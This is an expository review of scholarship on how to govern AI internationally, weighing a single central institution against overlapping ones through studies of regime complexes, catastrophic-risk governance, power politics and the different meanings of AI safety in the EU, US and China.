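Supporters of a patchwork of AI institutions mostly want to improve the existing one. In the Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Emma Klein and Stewart Patrick argue that governments have to make progress in several areas at once, with different partners in each and often without a treaty. They divide the work into building scientific understanding, setting standards, sharing AI's benefits and protecting collective security.

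They favour a standing scientific body that could grow out of the expert report commissioned at Britain's AI Safety Summit in 2023. The body would also keep a public register of advanced civilian research. Because the IPCC takes six or seven years over each assessment, they suggest separate panels on particular questions and a way to alert governments to dangers as they appear.

On standards, Klein and Patrick want existing organizations to learn enough about AI to deal with it in their own fields, rather than leaving the whole job to one new agency. The International Civil Aviation Organization would work on aircraft, for example, and the WHO on medicine. They say governments should negotiate common principles from the start to limit contradictions, and should include rivals such as China in at least some of the talks. They cite cyberspace as a warning, because disagreement among the major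 powers left its governance extremely fragmented.

In *Global AI governance* (2024), Roberts, Hine and colleagues call the existing arrangement a weak regime complex because its institutions have some links but mostly work separately. All 193 members of UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency, adopted a recommendation on AI ethics in 2021. By early 2023, fewer than a quarter had worked with the agency to put it into practice, and the rest faced no penalty. Roberts and colleagues reject an AI agency modelled on the IAEA, partly because it would need unprecedented powers and partly because technology companies would have strong commercial reasons to capture it.

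They propose that governments align the goals of existing institutions, share more information and create ways to settle conflicts between those institutions. Creating new institutions is a lower priority because each one could add to the fragmentation. The most urgent need is an authoritative source of expertise. They suggest that the OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, could fill this role temporarily. The G20 would commission specific projects from it, as it has on international tax, so that governments outside the OECD would be more willing to accept the results.

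Roberts and colleagues use climate policy as a precedent. After the Copenhagen summit failed to produce a comprehensive treaty in 2009, governments did more to encourage action by cities, companies and individual states. This kept cooperation going when central bargaining had stalled, but the world still emitted more carbon dioxide from fossil fuels in 2024 than in 2009. The precedent is therefore more encouraging about the amount of activity than about its results, though a central treaty might have done no better.

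*Network architecture for global AI policy*, by Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues (2025), is the most confident defence of overlapping institutions. They call efforts to consolidate AI governance premature and compare the present arrangement to the internet, which has no central governing body and can reroute data when a path fails. They want governments to bring more countries into agreements that begin in the G7, a group of seven wealthy democracies, and to give poorer countries a larger part in writing technical standards. They also want national rules made compatible, so that companies cannot exploit the differences. The Brookings Institution, which published the paper, receives donations from Meta and Microsoft, which a strong central regulator would have to supervise. Brookings states that donations do not influence its findings.

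The internet is an awkward model for a dangerous technology. Its early failures were survivable, so its engineers could later add the security and privacy protections that Kerry and colleagues acknowledge were missing at first.

On science, these proposals are close to the centralizers' more modest ones. Klein and Patrick want a standing scientific body, and Roberts and colleagues want one source of expertise that others will follow. LaForge, Slaughter and colleagues, in *Complexity and the Global Governance of AI*, would accept the Global AI Observatory that some centralizers favour, but think it could be a network of regional offices. The main disagreement is over authority. Neither Roberts and colleagues nor Kerry and colleagues propose a body that could stop a dangerous project.

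### When overlap works as a backup

Kerry and colleagues argue that having several centres of effort protects against the failure of any one. Whether it does depends on whether one working safeguard is enough or all of them are needed. If three independent safeguards each fail with probability 0.3, the chance of overall failure is 0.027 when one is enough and 0.657 when all three are needed.

- If any one of them is enough to prevent harm, harm occurs only when all three fail: 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.027.
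- If all three have to hold, harm occurs when at least one fails: 1 − (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7) = 0.657.

A single safeguard of the same quality would fail with probability 0.3. Adding two more makes failure about one-eleventh as likely if any one of the three is enough, but more than twice as likely if all three have to work.

Three agencies that examine the same AI system, each with the power to block its release, back one another up. Even if they had to share a single agency's budget and each became less reliable than that agency, they would still do better together as long as each failed less than about two-thirds of the time. Three agencies that each supervise the laboratories in their own region don't back one another up in this way, and a failure by any one of them endangers all three regions.

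Many real arrangements combine the two patterns. If three inspectors can each detect a violation but only one council can order a halt, and each inspector and the council has a 0.3 probability of failing, the overall chance of failure is about 0.32. With one inspector it would be 0.51. Adding more inspectors cannot reduce the risk below the council's own 0.3.

Safeguards can also fail together. Suppose that all three agencies rely on the developer's own safety tests, and that with probability 0.1 the tests miss a danger, so all three agencies miss it too. If each agency's total failure rate stays at 0.3, the chance that all three fail rises from 0.027 to about 0.11. Adding more agencies that rely on the same tests could not bring it below 0.1.

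These probabilities are invented, but shared causes of failure are easy to find in AI governance. The G7 asked for a study of AI in 2016, the OECD developed it into principles, and the G20 based its own declaration on them. If the OECD overlooked a risk, the G20 probably did too. Kerry and colleagues use this history to illustrate how institutions build on one another and make the system more resilient. The history is good evidence that ideas spread between institutions, but much weaker evidence that one institution will catch another's mistakes.

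### Do institutions adjust to one another?

The case for polycentric governance also depends on institutions taking account of one another without a central authority forcing them to. There are signs of this in AI. The Global Partnership on AI and the OECD combined their networks of experts in 2024, and the OECD developed a system for companies to report how they follow the G7's code of conduct. But in both cases, governments that already agreed were using one organization to help another. The bodies shared many members, and the G7 had been giving the OECD work on AI for years.

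Examples of adjustment are harder to find where governments are rivals or organizations compete for the same work. Roberts and colleagues note that China did not belong to the Global Partnership, and that four international organizations were writing technical standards for AI. They thought two separate systems of AI governance were forming, one around China.

Several scholars who favour a decentralized approach to climate change expect coordination to take deliberate work. In *Strengthening the Transnational Regime Complex for Climate Change*, Abbott (2013) wants leading organizations to strengthen the complex by using incentives and support to recruit and steer others they cannot command, which he calls orchestration. Charles Sabel and Victor, in a brief for the Stanley Foundation on the 2015 Paris Agreement, favour flexibility and experiment but argue that countries also need serious reviews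 to find out which policies work. They warned that the agreement might have little effect without institutions to conduct these reviews, and suggested that the United States, China and the European Union volunteer their policies for the first round.

Under complex systems theory, a good result is not guaranteed either. LaForge and colleagues describe systems that organize themselves around stable patterns, some of them harmful, and some of their advice is about moving a system out of a harmful pattern. Dozens of AI bodies could settle into a stable division of labour in which none of them was responsible for the most dangerous work.

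Those who expect institutions to adjust without prompting assume something like a well-functioning market, in which good institutions attract members and bad ones lose them. Keohane and Victor use market language when they call integrated regimes monopolies. But competition improves a product only if buyers can judge its quality and suffer when they choose badly. A state that joins the body with the weakest safety rules keeps the savings, while other countries share the harm. Bad institutions also do not reliably close, since a small secretariat can survive for years on modest dues.

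Keohane and Victor's plan for carbon credits illustrates how much deliberate design such a market needs. They would let governments set competing standards for credits, but would also make buyers liable for the quality of the credits they bought, so that buyers had a reason to check. Someone would have to write and enforce that rule. An equivalent rule for pathogens or advanced AI would be harder to devise, because the flaws in a safety regime might become obvious only after a disaster, and no government or company could pay for the damage.

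## The view that the design matters more than the number of institutions

Some researchers who study catastrophic risks think the number of institutions explains little of why governance succeeds or fails. They put more weight on what an institution has the power to do and whether governments can change or replace it when it goes wrong. Luke Kemp, of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, co-wrote two of the main studies: a survey of the rules on ten global dangers and the 2020 analysis of AI governance by Cihon and colleagues.

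### Ten dangers compared

Rhodes and Kemp (2024), in *The Cartography of Global Catastrophic Governance*, call a risk globally catastrophic if it could plausibly kill a tenth of the world's population. Their survey, first published in 2020, covers eight hazards that could do this directly and two "drivers", inequality and ecological collapse, which leave societies less able to withstand a shock. For each, they mapped the main treaties, organizations and expert networks, then judged what these covered and which gaps most needed attention. The ratings are expert judgements that another team might have made differently.

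| Danger | What Rhodes and Kemp found | Main gaps |
|---|---|---|
| AI | Voluntary principles, company self-regulation, scattered UN work | No binding rules on human-level AI, autonomous weapons or cyberwarfare |
| Asteroid impact | Good monitoring and research on deflection | Preparing for an impact that nobody prevents |
| Pandemics, biological and chemical warfare | Many treaties and agencies | No inspections for biological weapons, and weak national defences against outbreaks |
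| Climate change | A UN convention and many other bodies | No plan for tipping points or extreme warming |
| Solar geoengineering | Non-binding decisions and treaties written for other purposes | Almost no binding rules on research or use |
| Unknown risks | Some national forecasting | No established global process for spotting them |
| Nuclear warfare | Many treaties, inspections and a strong norm against use | Little preparation for the aftermath of a large war |
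| Super-volcanic eruption | Networks of observatories | No global body with a mandate |
| Inequality (driver) | Exchange of tax information, aid provisions in treaties | No direct rules on wealth or income |
| Ecological collapse (driver) | Effective rules on ozone, many weaker treaties | Nitrogen, phosphorus, fresh water and airborne particles |

In this survey, the number of institutions is not reliably linked to success. Work on asteroids centers on one UN committee, and the technical side functions well. Work on climate change centers on one UN convention, yet emissions were still on course for dangerous warming. Few institutions deal with volcanoes, and coverage is poor, although Rhodes and Kemp report that super-eruptions occur about once in 17,000 years and catastrophic asteroid impacts only once in several hundred thousand. At least six agreements cover nitrogen pollution, and this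 division seems to have held back progress.

The dangers differ in so many ways that these contrasts prove little on their own, but the Chemical Weapons Convention and the Biological Weapons Convention allow a closer comparison. Each bans a whole class of weapons and is the main agreement in its field. At the time of the survey, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which implements the first treaty, had about 500 staff, a yearly budget of around €70 million and a system of inspections. The Biological Weapons Convention had a support unit of three people. It had no inspections because negotiations to create them had failed in the early 2000s. Centralization cannot explain the difference, but the nature of the weapons might explain some of it, since a laboratory can use the same equipment for vaccines and for weapons, which makes inspection harder.

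Rhodes and Kemp note that no central body has the power to coordinate the world's response to catastrophic risks, or even to watch for them, but they do not propose a global regulator. They want researchers to look for measures that would help against several dangers at once. For example, an asteroid impact, a super-eruption and a nuclear war could each cool the planet and ruin harvests, so preparing for one would help with the others. They would also strengthen forecasting at the UN and study how the drivers and hazards affect one another. They suggest a coordinating body for the whole UN system only if acting on one risk is found to make another worse.

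Their most original proposal is for "tail risk treaties", which would rapidly tighten when scientists detected early signs of a catastrophic change. Existing climate agreements focus on the likely amount of warming and have no special procedure for an unlikely disaster. Under a tail risk treaty, governments would agree in advance on a warning sign and on what each would do when it appeared, so that they would not have to start negotiating during an emergency.

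Much would depend on how reliable the warning was. Suppose an ice sheet has a 1 per cent chance each year of starting to collapse, and an indicator detects nine in ten real collapses but also gives a false alarm in 5 per cent of ordinary years. Only about 15 per cent of its alarms would be real. Governments might still be right to act on a 15 per cent chance of disaster, but their first steps would have to be reversible, or a few false alarms might end support for the treaty. Rhodes and Kemp recommend such treaties mainly for environmental risks. An engineered pathogen might leave little or no time between the first sign and the disaster.

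### Six considerations for AI

Cihon and colleagues ask whether governments should centralize AI governance. They take six considerations from research on international institutions, illustrate them with historical examples from other regimes, and ask how far each applies to AI. The journal version, *Fragmentation and the Future*, draws on trade, environmental and security regimes and applies the results to high-level machine intelligence, AI that could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

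| Consideration | Direction | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Political power | For centralization | Concentrated authority has more influence on states and on other organizations |
| Efficiency and participation | For centralization | One secretariat and one set of meetings cost less |
| Slowness and brittleness | Against | A central body takes long to create and may then fail, fall under outside control or refuse to change |
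| Breadth and depth | Against | Strict rules keep states out, and rules lenient enough for everyone achieve little |
| Forum shopping | Either | A choice of forums can break a deadlock or help states avoid strict rules |
| Policy coordination | Either | One body can prevent contradictions, but separate bodies may adjust to one another and be more inventive |

Cihon and colleagues do not weight these considerations or add them up. Two governments could agree on every row of the table and still want different institutions if one mainly feared contradictory rules and the other mainly feared a captured regulator.

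Design also affects more than the last two rows. A central regulator gives companies a single target to lobby, which could make capture easier. But Cihon and colleagues note that a patchwork is open to capture too, because powerful actors can afford to send representatives to every forum and smaller ones cannot. They conclude that brittleness depends far more on the details of an institution than on centralization. They add that a patchwork would fail as badly as a central body only if all its parts failed at once, though this is true only if the remaining parts can take over the work of those that fail.

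Every international agreement faces a tension between broad membership and strict rules, but the tension is worse for a central body meant to be both powerful and universal. Cihon and colleagues expect that such a body would have to restrict its membership or weaken its rules. The states that lead in AI have resisted binding limits in related fields such as cyberwarfare, so the states that a strict AI agency most needed might not join.

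The evidence on coordination is mixed. UN climate conferences have asked other organizations to reduce emissions within their own fields, and several have tried. In trade, a general agreement and many smaller ones came together in the WTO. Cihon and colleagues treat this as a case of institutions organizing themselves, but note that it took decades, with long periods of inaction and forum shopping.

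### How a central body could be worse

Cihon and colleagues warn that a badly designed central institution could be "a fate worse than fragmentation". International organizations are hard to reform once states have settled into their procedures. An ineffective one may stay in place and block better efforts, because governments can say that an institution already covers the subject. If it fails publicly, it may also discredit better proposals later. A weak body that is one of several does less damage, since governments can work around it.

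The warning has a simple mathematical form. Let F be the value of keeping the patchwork, G the value of a good central body and B the value of a bad one, where G is greater than F and F is greater than B. If p is the probability that the new body turns out well, founding it is worthwhile on average when

p > (F − B) / (G − B).

If, using invented values, a good central body is worth 10, the patchwork 4 and a bad central body 1, centralizing is worthwhile only if the probability of getting a good body is above one third. If a bad body would block the response to a catastrophe, and so is worth −20, the probability must be above 80 per cent. The case for centralizing is stronger when the patchwork is itself likely to end in disaster. If the patchwork is worth −10 and a bad body is still worth −20, the required probability falls back to one third.

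Nobody can measure these quantities for AI, but the formula separates two ways of improving the odds. Founders can try to raise p by designing the body well, or raise B by limiting the harm a failed body would do. Raising B may be easier because it does not require them to predict which design will work.

Waiting also carries a risk. Cihon and colleagues observe that early choices shape later ones, even in other regimes. A European treaty on air pollution influenced the Montreal Protocol's approach of fixed targets and timetables, which Kyoto's negotiators copied. Most countries still frame their climate pledges that way. The first rules for AI may likewise become the model for later ones, even if nobody has tested them.

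### Watching the patchwork

For the time being, Cihon and colleagues expect fragmentation to persist, and recommend that someone monitor it. Their scheme has three parts:

- Conflict: how far do the principles and rules of different institutions contradict one another over time?
- Coordination: are the institutions taking steps to complement one another, such as joint projects or formal liaison?
- Catalyst: are they organizing themselves to fill gaps before a problem becomes urgent?

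Researchers would survey officials and experts, map which institutions cite one another, and use language-processing software to find contradictions between official texts. The results would help in deciding whether to centralize further. Cihon and colleagues suggest assigning regular reviews to the OECD's AI observatory or to the UN Chief Executives Board, which brings together the heads of UN agencies. Either way, organizations would be assessing a system in which they have a stake.

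The scheme's software could have detected the conflict over hydrofluorocarbons as soon as states adopted the Kyoto Protocol, but it would not have helped to persuade governments to pay for replacements.

Gaps are harder to detect than contradictions because there is no text for the software to read. Two vague declarations will also score well for consistency, since neither is specific enough to contradict the other. The third question is therefore the most important for catastrophic risks, and it depends most on human judgement. A reviewer would need a list of dangers drawn up independently of what the institutions already do. Rhodes and Kemp's survey is an early version of such a list.

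### When the technology changes the law

Maas, one of Cihon's co-authors, extends the analysis in *Architectures of Global AI Governance* (2025), arguing that institutions for AI must cope with changes in how people use AI, in international law as a result of AI, and in the politics among the institutions themselves. Even a well-designed arrangement that suits today's AI may therefore fail later.

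On the first kind of change, Maas wants regulators to focus more on what AI does to society than on the technology itself. A rule tied to a technical measure can quickly become outdated. In *Infrequently asked questions about my new book 'Architectures of Global AI Governance'*, Maas mentions the American threshold for what counted as a supercomputer, which the government revised six times in about a decade. It rose more than 400-fold, from 195 million operations per second in 1991 to 85,000 million by 2001. One government could make these changes by itself, but a treaty that set a similar limit for AI would need a way to update it without every member having to ratify each change.

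*A Review of Matthijs M. Maas' Book, Architectures of Global AI Governance* (Rayón-Viña, 2026) describes three ways AI can alter the law. It can expose gaps that force the law to develop, as driverless cars have done with a road traffic treaty that assumed a human driver. It can displace established practice when officials hand legal work to software. It can also help destroy a regime if states cannot agree how to adapt old rules or if someone uses AI to undermine the institutions that apply them. Maas is cautious about automating international law, partly because an adversary might deceive the software by planting false data. An inspectorate that relied on AI to read developers' records would have the same weakness.

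The book's third subject is the regime complex. Maas lays out five steps for analysing it: examine where new regimes come from and whether they are politically viable, map the existing institutions, track whether they are becoming more fragmented or more integrated, assess the effects, and look for ways to improve the complex. The aim is a set of institutions that is effective, coherent and resilient to the disruption that AI causes. These qualities can conflict. If every institution adopts the same definition of a dangerous system, the rules become more coherent, but they will all share any mistake in it.

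The 2020 paper did not favor either one institution or many. According to Rayón-Viña, Maas now regards a dense, polycentric arrangement as the most realistic prospect and defends it as more flexible. Maas adds that a regime can work without being a centralized, worldwide and comprehensive treaty. Rayón-Viña doubts that many governments have the specialist staff to apply such an elaborate framework, and says the book does little to explain why those who profit from secrecy or speed would accept restraint. This weakness matters most to writers such as Chesterman, who consider power more important than institutional structure.

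### Complicated and complex risks

In *Governing Complexity*, Kreienkamp and Pegram (2020) derive requirements for governance from the nature of the risks, distinguishing complicated problems from complex ones. A complicated problem has many parts, but they interact in fixed and predictable ways, so officials can write rules and expect them to have the intended effect. In a complex problem, several causes feed back on one another, and a small change may do nothing or upset the whole system. They argue that governments built their main institutions for complicated problems, and that climate breakdown or a dangerous general AI would be complex.

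Covid-19 illustrates the difference. When the authorities sounded too confident early in the pandemic, some people later stopped trusting them and resisted masks and vaccines. Infections rose, governments imposed stricter measures, and public resistance grew. Fisher and Sandberg (2022), in *A safe governance space for humanity*, use this sequence to show that governments are part of the systems they try to govern. They criticize most writers on catastrophic risk for starting with a favourite kind of institution and then applying it to the world. Their own method is to begin with the behaviour of complex systems, from which they derive five conditions that they consider necessary, though perhaps not sufficient:

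- Recognition: those in charge accept that they cannot fully predict or control events.
- Flexibility and speed: they can change course quickly.
- Integrated monitoring and action: they keep track of the system and act on what they learn.
- Cooperation and coordination: individuals, groups and states work together.
- Resilience and preparedness: society has invested in advance in recovering from a shock or adapting to it.

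Fisher and Sandberg discuss difficulties with several of these conditions. For example, some systems recover more and more slowly from small disturbances before they tip into a new state, which gives a useful warning, but others tip without warning. Such cases would limit the tail risk treaties that Rhodes and Kemp propose. A measure can also become less reliable once it is an official target, because people learn to improve the number without improving what it is supposed to represent.

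They scored 14 proposed approaches against the five conditions. Three met all five, including Dynamic Adaptive Policy Pathways, a planning method in which officials map out alternative courses of action and decide in advance when to switch between them. Dispersing authority and orchestrating the interactions between institutions each met only one. These low scores count against two ideas popular with defenders of overlapping institutions, but they give little support to centralization, because the successful approaches are ways of making decisions that a single agency or a dozen could adopt. Those approaches don't settle who has the authority to decide, which is the hardest question when governments disagree.

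"Necessary" is also too strong for some risks. An asteroid's path is predictable, and a few space agencies could probably deflect one without much epistemic humility. Rhodes and Kemp's survey found that technical work on asteroids was going well under fairly conventional arrangements. Old institutions may also be slow for reasons unrelated to complexity. The UN Security Council can pass a binding resolution within days when its permanent members agree, and disagreement among them is the usual cause of delay.

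Fisher and Sandberg call it dangerous to rely on strengthening the existing global system, whereas Roberts and colleagues recommend doing so for AI. The two positions differ less in practice than in principle, because new decision-making methods would need an institution to use them, and governments could introduce them in an existing institution more quickly than they could found a replacement.

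### Designs between one institution and many

Several designs combine a common centre with separate parts. The most familiar is the framework convention, in which states first agree on general aims and a permanent forum, and willing states later accept stricter duties in protocols. The Vienna Convention and the Montreal Protocol followed this pattern on ozone. So did the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose members added a protocol banning blinding lasers. But a framework cannot make states agree to stricter rules. Rhodes and Kemp found that the great powers' lack of interest had prevented a similar protocol on autonomous weapons.

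A modular body would divide the subject further. States would share a secretariat and information but could join separate agreements on separate topics. Cihon and colleagues discuss a proposal to split the military uses of AI into treaties on testing standards, liability and limits to operational use. Each treaty could begin with a critical mass of important states, so that a dispute over one would not delay the others. But governments may sign only the modules that require little of them. A module for a weakest-link risk should therefore take effect only when it covers nearly all the laboratories or developers capable of causing the harm, however many states that involves.

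Sunset clauses address the danger of being stuck with a bad institution by ending an agreement on a fixed date unless its members renew it. In the earlier example, suppose that governments could close a failed body and restore the patchwork at a loss of one unit of value. A bad body would then be worth 3 instead of 1, and the required probability of success would fall from one third to one seventh. But a renewal date gives every member a chance to demand concessions, and protection might lapse just when it was most needed. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty originally had a term of 25 years, and in 1995 its members extended it indefinitely because most of them valued permanence more. Cihon and colleagues also mention periodic renegotiation and rules based on broad principles, which allow revision without the threat of a sudden end.

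Governments can also leave existing organizations in place and have one of them guide the others, which Abbott calls orchestration. The UN Environment Programme has tried to do this for environmental treaties, but Rhodes and Kemp find that it has often struggled because it has too few resources.

A fifth possibility is for the members of a regime complex to agree on who decides what. The political scientists C. Randall Henning and Tyler Pratt compare regime complexes on two dimensions: how much authority some institutions have over others, and how clearly the institutions divide the work. Food safety has some of both. The Codex Alimentarius Commission, a joint body of the WHO and the Food and Agriculture Organization, writes international food standards. Since 1995 the WTO has presumed that national safety rules are acceptable if they conform to these standards. Food specialists write the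 standards and trade panels settle the disputes, and neither organization had to absorb the other. The arrangement also gives exporters more reason to fight over votes in the commission.

Something similar could work for AI. Governments could agree that when one scientific body finds a system dangerous, every other forum will accept that finding. Aviation and health agencies would keep their own work. This would give centralizers the single verdict they want from inspection without a single regulator. It would also concentrate pressure on the scientific body, which would need secure funding and protection from governments and companies.

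### Whether "it depends" can guide a decision

The historical method behind much of this work has an obvious weakness. Cihon and colleagues support each consideration with a few episodes chosen to illustrate it, rather than starting with a complete list of regimes and checking how often central ones did better. The same case can also be used to support both sides. Rhodes and Kemp treat the ozone regime as a model of effective diplomacy, while Cihon and colleagues use it to show how separate treaties can contradict each other. There is also little evidence about the people who would have to carry out reforms. *Global policymakers and catastrophic risk*, an interview study, says that research on catastrophic risk has included very little empirical work on policymakers' views.

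Even if a larger sample showed that central bodies had better records, the cause might be prior agreement among governments rather than centralization. Governments are most willing to create a strong central body when they already want similar things, as Keohane and Victor argued, and cooperation is easier in those conditions whatever the structure. Cihon and colleagues acknowledge a version of this problem. The International Monetary Fund, the World Bank and the WTO all had American support, so their strength may simply have come from American power.

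This view also risks being circular, because calling an institution well designed is close to saying that it would do good. If an agency fails, its defenders can always blame the design. The claim can be tested only if someone specifies the design beforehand. Cihon and colleagues partly do this by asking for an institution that is powerful and adaptable and has a manageable mandate covering a coherent set of issues. But power and adaptability conflict. A body that can change its rules by majority vote adapts quickly, but its members must accept duties they cannot foresee, and some of the most important states will refuse.

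Even so, these studies are enough to support a workable rule. Governments should centralize a function if a single gap in it would defeat everyone's efforts, provided that the states and companies able to cause the harm will take part. They should leave other functions where they are, unless monitoring finds a serious gap or conflict that the existing bodies have failed to fix. Any new body should have a review date and a way to close it. Under this rule, the case for centralizing inspections of the most dangerous work is stronger than the case for centralizing research funding or ethical guidelines.

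The rule still needs a definition of failure, or governments could monitor the patchwork forever. They could agree on that definition in advance, much as a tail risk treaty would. For example, they might agree to open negotiations within six months if two consecutive yearly reviews found that no institution had authority over AI-enabled attacks on power grids. This trigger would stop governments from quietly dropping the question, but a government that disliked the likely answer could still attend the talks and refuse to agree to anything.

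## The view that power decides before structure does

A powerful government can refuse to join a central institution, weaken it during negotiations or leave later. Some scholars conclude that the form of international institutions mostly reflects who holds power, so anyone who proposes a better structure must first explain why powerful states would accept it. Susan Strange's critique of regime analysis in the early 1980s was an early version of this view. Later writers added that strong states can use a patchwork of institutions to keep their power.

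### Why strong states gain from separate agreements

Benvenisti and Downs (2007) argue in *The Empire's New Clothes* that fragmentation is partly an accident, but that powerful states, above all the United States, also maintain it because it preserves their dominance at a time when open hierarchy looks illegitimate.

The argument starts with weak states, which are numerous and have varied economies and institutions, so they seldom all want the same thing on any one subject. Small groups inside a country often solve this problem by trading votes. For example, a legislator from a farming district votes for a new port in return for support for crop insurance. The trade works only if the same assembly decides on both subjects, and few international bodies cover many subjects.

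Suppose three poor countries are negotiating with a rich one. One cares most about fishing rights, another about medicines and the third about data. Each makes a demand that would benefit it by 10 but harm each of the other two by 2. If each subject has its own treaty, every demand has one supporter among the poor countries and two opponents. At a conference on all three subjects, each poor country can back the whole package and gain 10 − 2 − 2 = 6. The rich country does better with three treaties, even if it negotiates each in good faith.

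Benvenisti and Downs describe four strategies that make it harder for weak states to combine:

- Strong states prefer many narrow agreements to a few broad ones, which leaves weak states with little to trade.
- They negotiate at one-time or infrequent conferences, where weak states have few chances to build alliances and return favours.
- They avoid creating officials or judges with independent authority, and limit that authority when they cannot avoid it.
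- They move to another venue, or create one, when the existing one becomes too responsive to weak states.

A powerful state can often win concessions just by threatening to move to another forum. A trade body can manage without a small island state but would struggle without the United States, so its other members have reason to give way to American demands.

Benvenisti and Downs accept that the early division of labour was largely accidental. The Allied powers of the 1930s and 1940s dealt with problems as they arose, using experts from ministries that were themselves specialized. But the UN Charter required agencies such as the International Monetary Fund (IMF) to coordinate through the UN's Economic and Social Council, and the great powers did nothing to help. Benvenisti and Downs suspect that they wanted to stop the council from rivalling the Security Council. The great powers' inaction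 is weak evidence of such a strategy, since governments that did not care about coordination would also have done nothing.

Weak states formally consent to the treaties they join. Benvenisti and Downs's *Comment on Nico Krisch, The Decay of Consent* (2014) quotes the legal scholar Joseph Weiler, who compares most states' consent to that of a computer user upgrading an operating system.

This argument supports centralization less than it seems to. A single agency for AI would unite the rules on AI but still be narrow by Benvenisti and Downs's standard. Poor countries could not use it to trade a vote on AI inspections for debt relief or access to vaccines. They might have more influence in a forum that dealt with all of these, though it would probably be slower and have less expertise in AI.

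### Why more rules can restrain the strong less

Strong states could benefit from fragmentation even if nobody planned it. Drezner (2007), in *Regime Proliferation and World Politics*, argues that power matters less when states move from no regime to one, but eventually matters more again as regimes multiply. A single regime restrains states because its clear rules give them a focal point, the economist Thomas Schelling's term for an option on which people converge because it stands out. Other states can also see when a government breaks the rules, which damages its reputation. Drezner does not measure how many regimes it takes before power starts to matter more again.

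When several sets of rules cover the same issue, none stands out, and it becomes harder to say who has broken them. In their dispute over genetically modified food, the United States cites WTO rules that require scientific proof of harm, while the European Union cites the Cartagena Protocol, which allows restrictions as a precaution. Each can claim to be obeying international law. When the legal arguments don't settle the dispute, the side that can do more harm to the other has the advantage.

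Using the rules also takes lawyers and technical specialists. Drezner (2009), in *The Power and Peril of International Regime Complexity*, notes that a poor government can hire a Western law firm, but then it needs money instead of staff. Campaign groups can supply some expertise, though he considers them an imperfect substitute. Centralizers similarly complain that small delegations cannot attend every meeting. In Drezner's view, strong states gain partly because those delegations are absent.

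Drezner's article belongs to a symposium whose editors were less sure whom overlapping rules favor. In *The Politics of International Regime Complexity*, Alter and Meunier (2007) report that such rules sometimes strengthen powerful states and sometimes help weaker states and campaign groups. In Cato Unbound's *The “Thickening” of Global Government* (2007), Drezner also raised the more hopeful possibility that organizations might improve if they had to compete for members. But they would improve mainly by the great powers' standards, because they would be competing to keep great powers from leaving.

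### Who would build a regime for AI

Chesterman applies the question of power to AI in a review of Maas's book. He counts more than 400 uses of "we" in the book's roughly 600 pages on what people should do about AI, but no mention of an architect. Explaining why humanity needs global rules does not explain why those with power would create them. States control markets and the supply of advanced chips, while a few companies decide which frontier systems to build, how quickly, with what safeguards, and when to release them.

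Chesterman's best evidence is the Global Digital Compact, which UN members adopted in 2024. They committed to making their own laws on digital technology comply with international law, but only "called on" companies to respect human rights. Governments at the same summit had neither the will nor the money for an ambitious new institution. According to Chesterman, companies increasingly accept regulation in theory but oppose specific proposals.

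Chesterman cites a 2024 UN count in which only seven states, all G7 members, took part in all seven of the most important AI initiatives, and a hundred or more took part in none. (Chesterman was principal researcher for the UN body that published the count.) Bringing in the absent states would be fairer but would do little to restrain the companies that train the most capable systems, nearly all of which are in the United States or China.

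Governments can still do a lot. American export controls limit who can buy the chips needed for frontier AI. In January 2025 the Biden administration extended controls to the weights (the learned numbers that make a model work) of some advanced models. The next administration declined to enforce the rule and moved to rescind it. By mid-2026, cybersecurity fears had led that administration to provide for government checks on frontier models before release. These checks were voluntary, as are the commitments in the White House accord of September 2026.

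These reversals suggest that Washington has lacked the will to regulate more than it has lacked the means. A government that can cut off another country's chip supply could presumably require companies on its own territory to hold a licence. The companies' influence may help explain why it has not done so, but that influence makes domestic politics in two or three countries more important than the design of a global agency.

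### Rivals without a shared problem

Max (2025), in *High vs. Low AGI*, doubts that the most sensitive AI belongs to a regime complex. AGI (artificial general intelligence) is AI that matches or exceeds people across many kinds of work. Max separates commercial systems, which companies build for customers, from strategic ones, which states develop for defence and intelligence. Max thinks the idea of a regime complex fits commercial AI reasonably well, since standards bodies, regulators and company ethics boards overlap and share some aims.

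Max sees only opposing camps in strategic AI. NATO's military programmes compete with China's, and China's campaign to make its own chips counters American export controls. The rivals have no common norms, do not reveal their capabilities and cannot verify each other's claims. If Max is right, merging institutions would not help, because the institutions that matter are trying to defeat one another.

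Max offers no data and relies heavily on an analogy with relations between the European Union and Russia. A 2020 study by Tom Casier found that trade, energy supply and academic exchange continued for years after security relations broke down. Max calls this a stable equilibrium and expects something similar for AI, with cooperation on technical standards alongside an arms race. But after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, the EU banned most Russian oil and bought far less Russian gas. If the analogy holds, commercial cooperation on AI might not survive a severe crisis either.

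Rivals have also made agreements without trusting each other. In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to destroy a whole class of missiles and to admit each other's inspectors. Their security interests were opposed, but both feared nuclear war. It is uncertain whether the United States and China will come to fear some uses of AI as much.

Commercial and strategic AI are also hard to separate. Chesterman describes a 2026 dispute between the US Defense Department and Anthropic over military use of Claude, the company's general-purpose model. Anthropic's chief executive asked that the military not use it for lethal decisions or mass domestic surveillance. An agreement on commercial models might therefore apply to some military uses, which is one reason a defence ministry might oppose it.

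### Three meanings of safety

Governments might fail to cooperate even without rivalry if they mean different things by "AI safety". *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (2026) tests this on official texts from the EU, the United States and China, published between 2023 and 2025. For each jurisdiction, Guo and Zhang built a network linking terms that appeared together within a moving 15-word window more often than chance would predict. In each network, they looked for the term with the most links, the terms best connected to other well-connected terms, and the words closest to "safety".

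| Jurisdiction | Term with the most links | Best-connected terms | Closest to "safety" |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | High risk | Conformity assessment, certifying bodies, quality management | Health, security |
| United States | Risk | Education, employment, finance | Robustness, reliability |
| China | *Anquan*, which means both safety and security | AI-generated content, labelling | Stability, evaluation |

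Guo and Zhang conclude that the EU governs AI as a product to certify, the United States as a system to make more reliable, and China as infrastructure that must not disturb social order. They call this "structural incommensurability" and offer it as an alternative to explanations based on rivalry. They argue that if the three are regulating different objects, it makes no sense to describe them as competing over a single asset.

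They acknowledge that official texts may differ from what regulators do, and that the study covers only three jurisdictions over three years. Some of the evidence is also thin. They count "robustness" in 15 windows of the American texts, but a single use of the word would fill that many. The texts also differ in kind, since the EU's include a binding law while the American ones include an executive order that President Trump revoked in January 2025.

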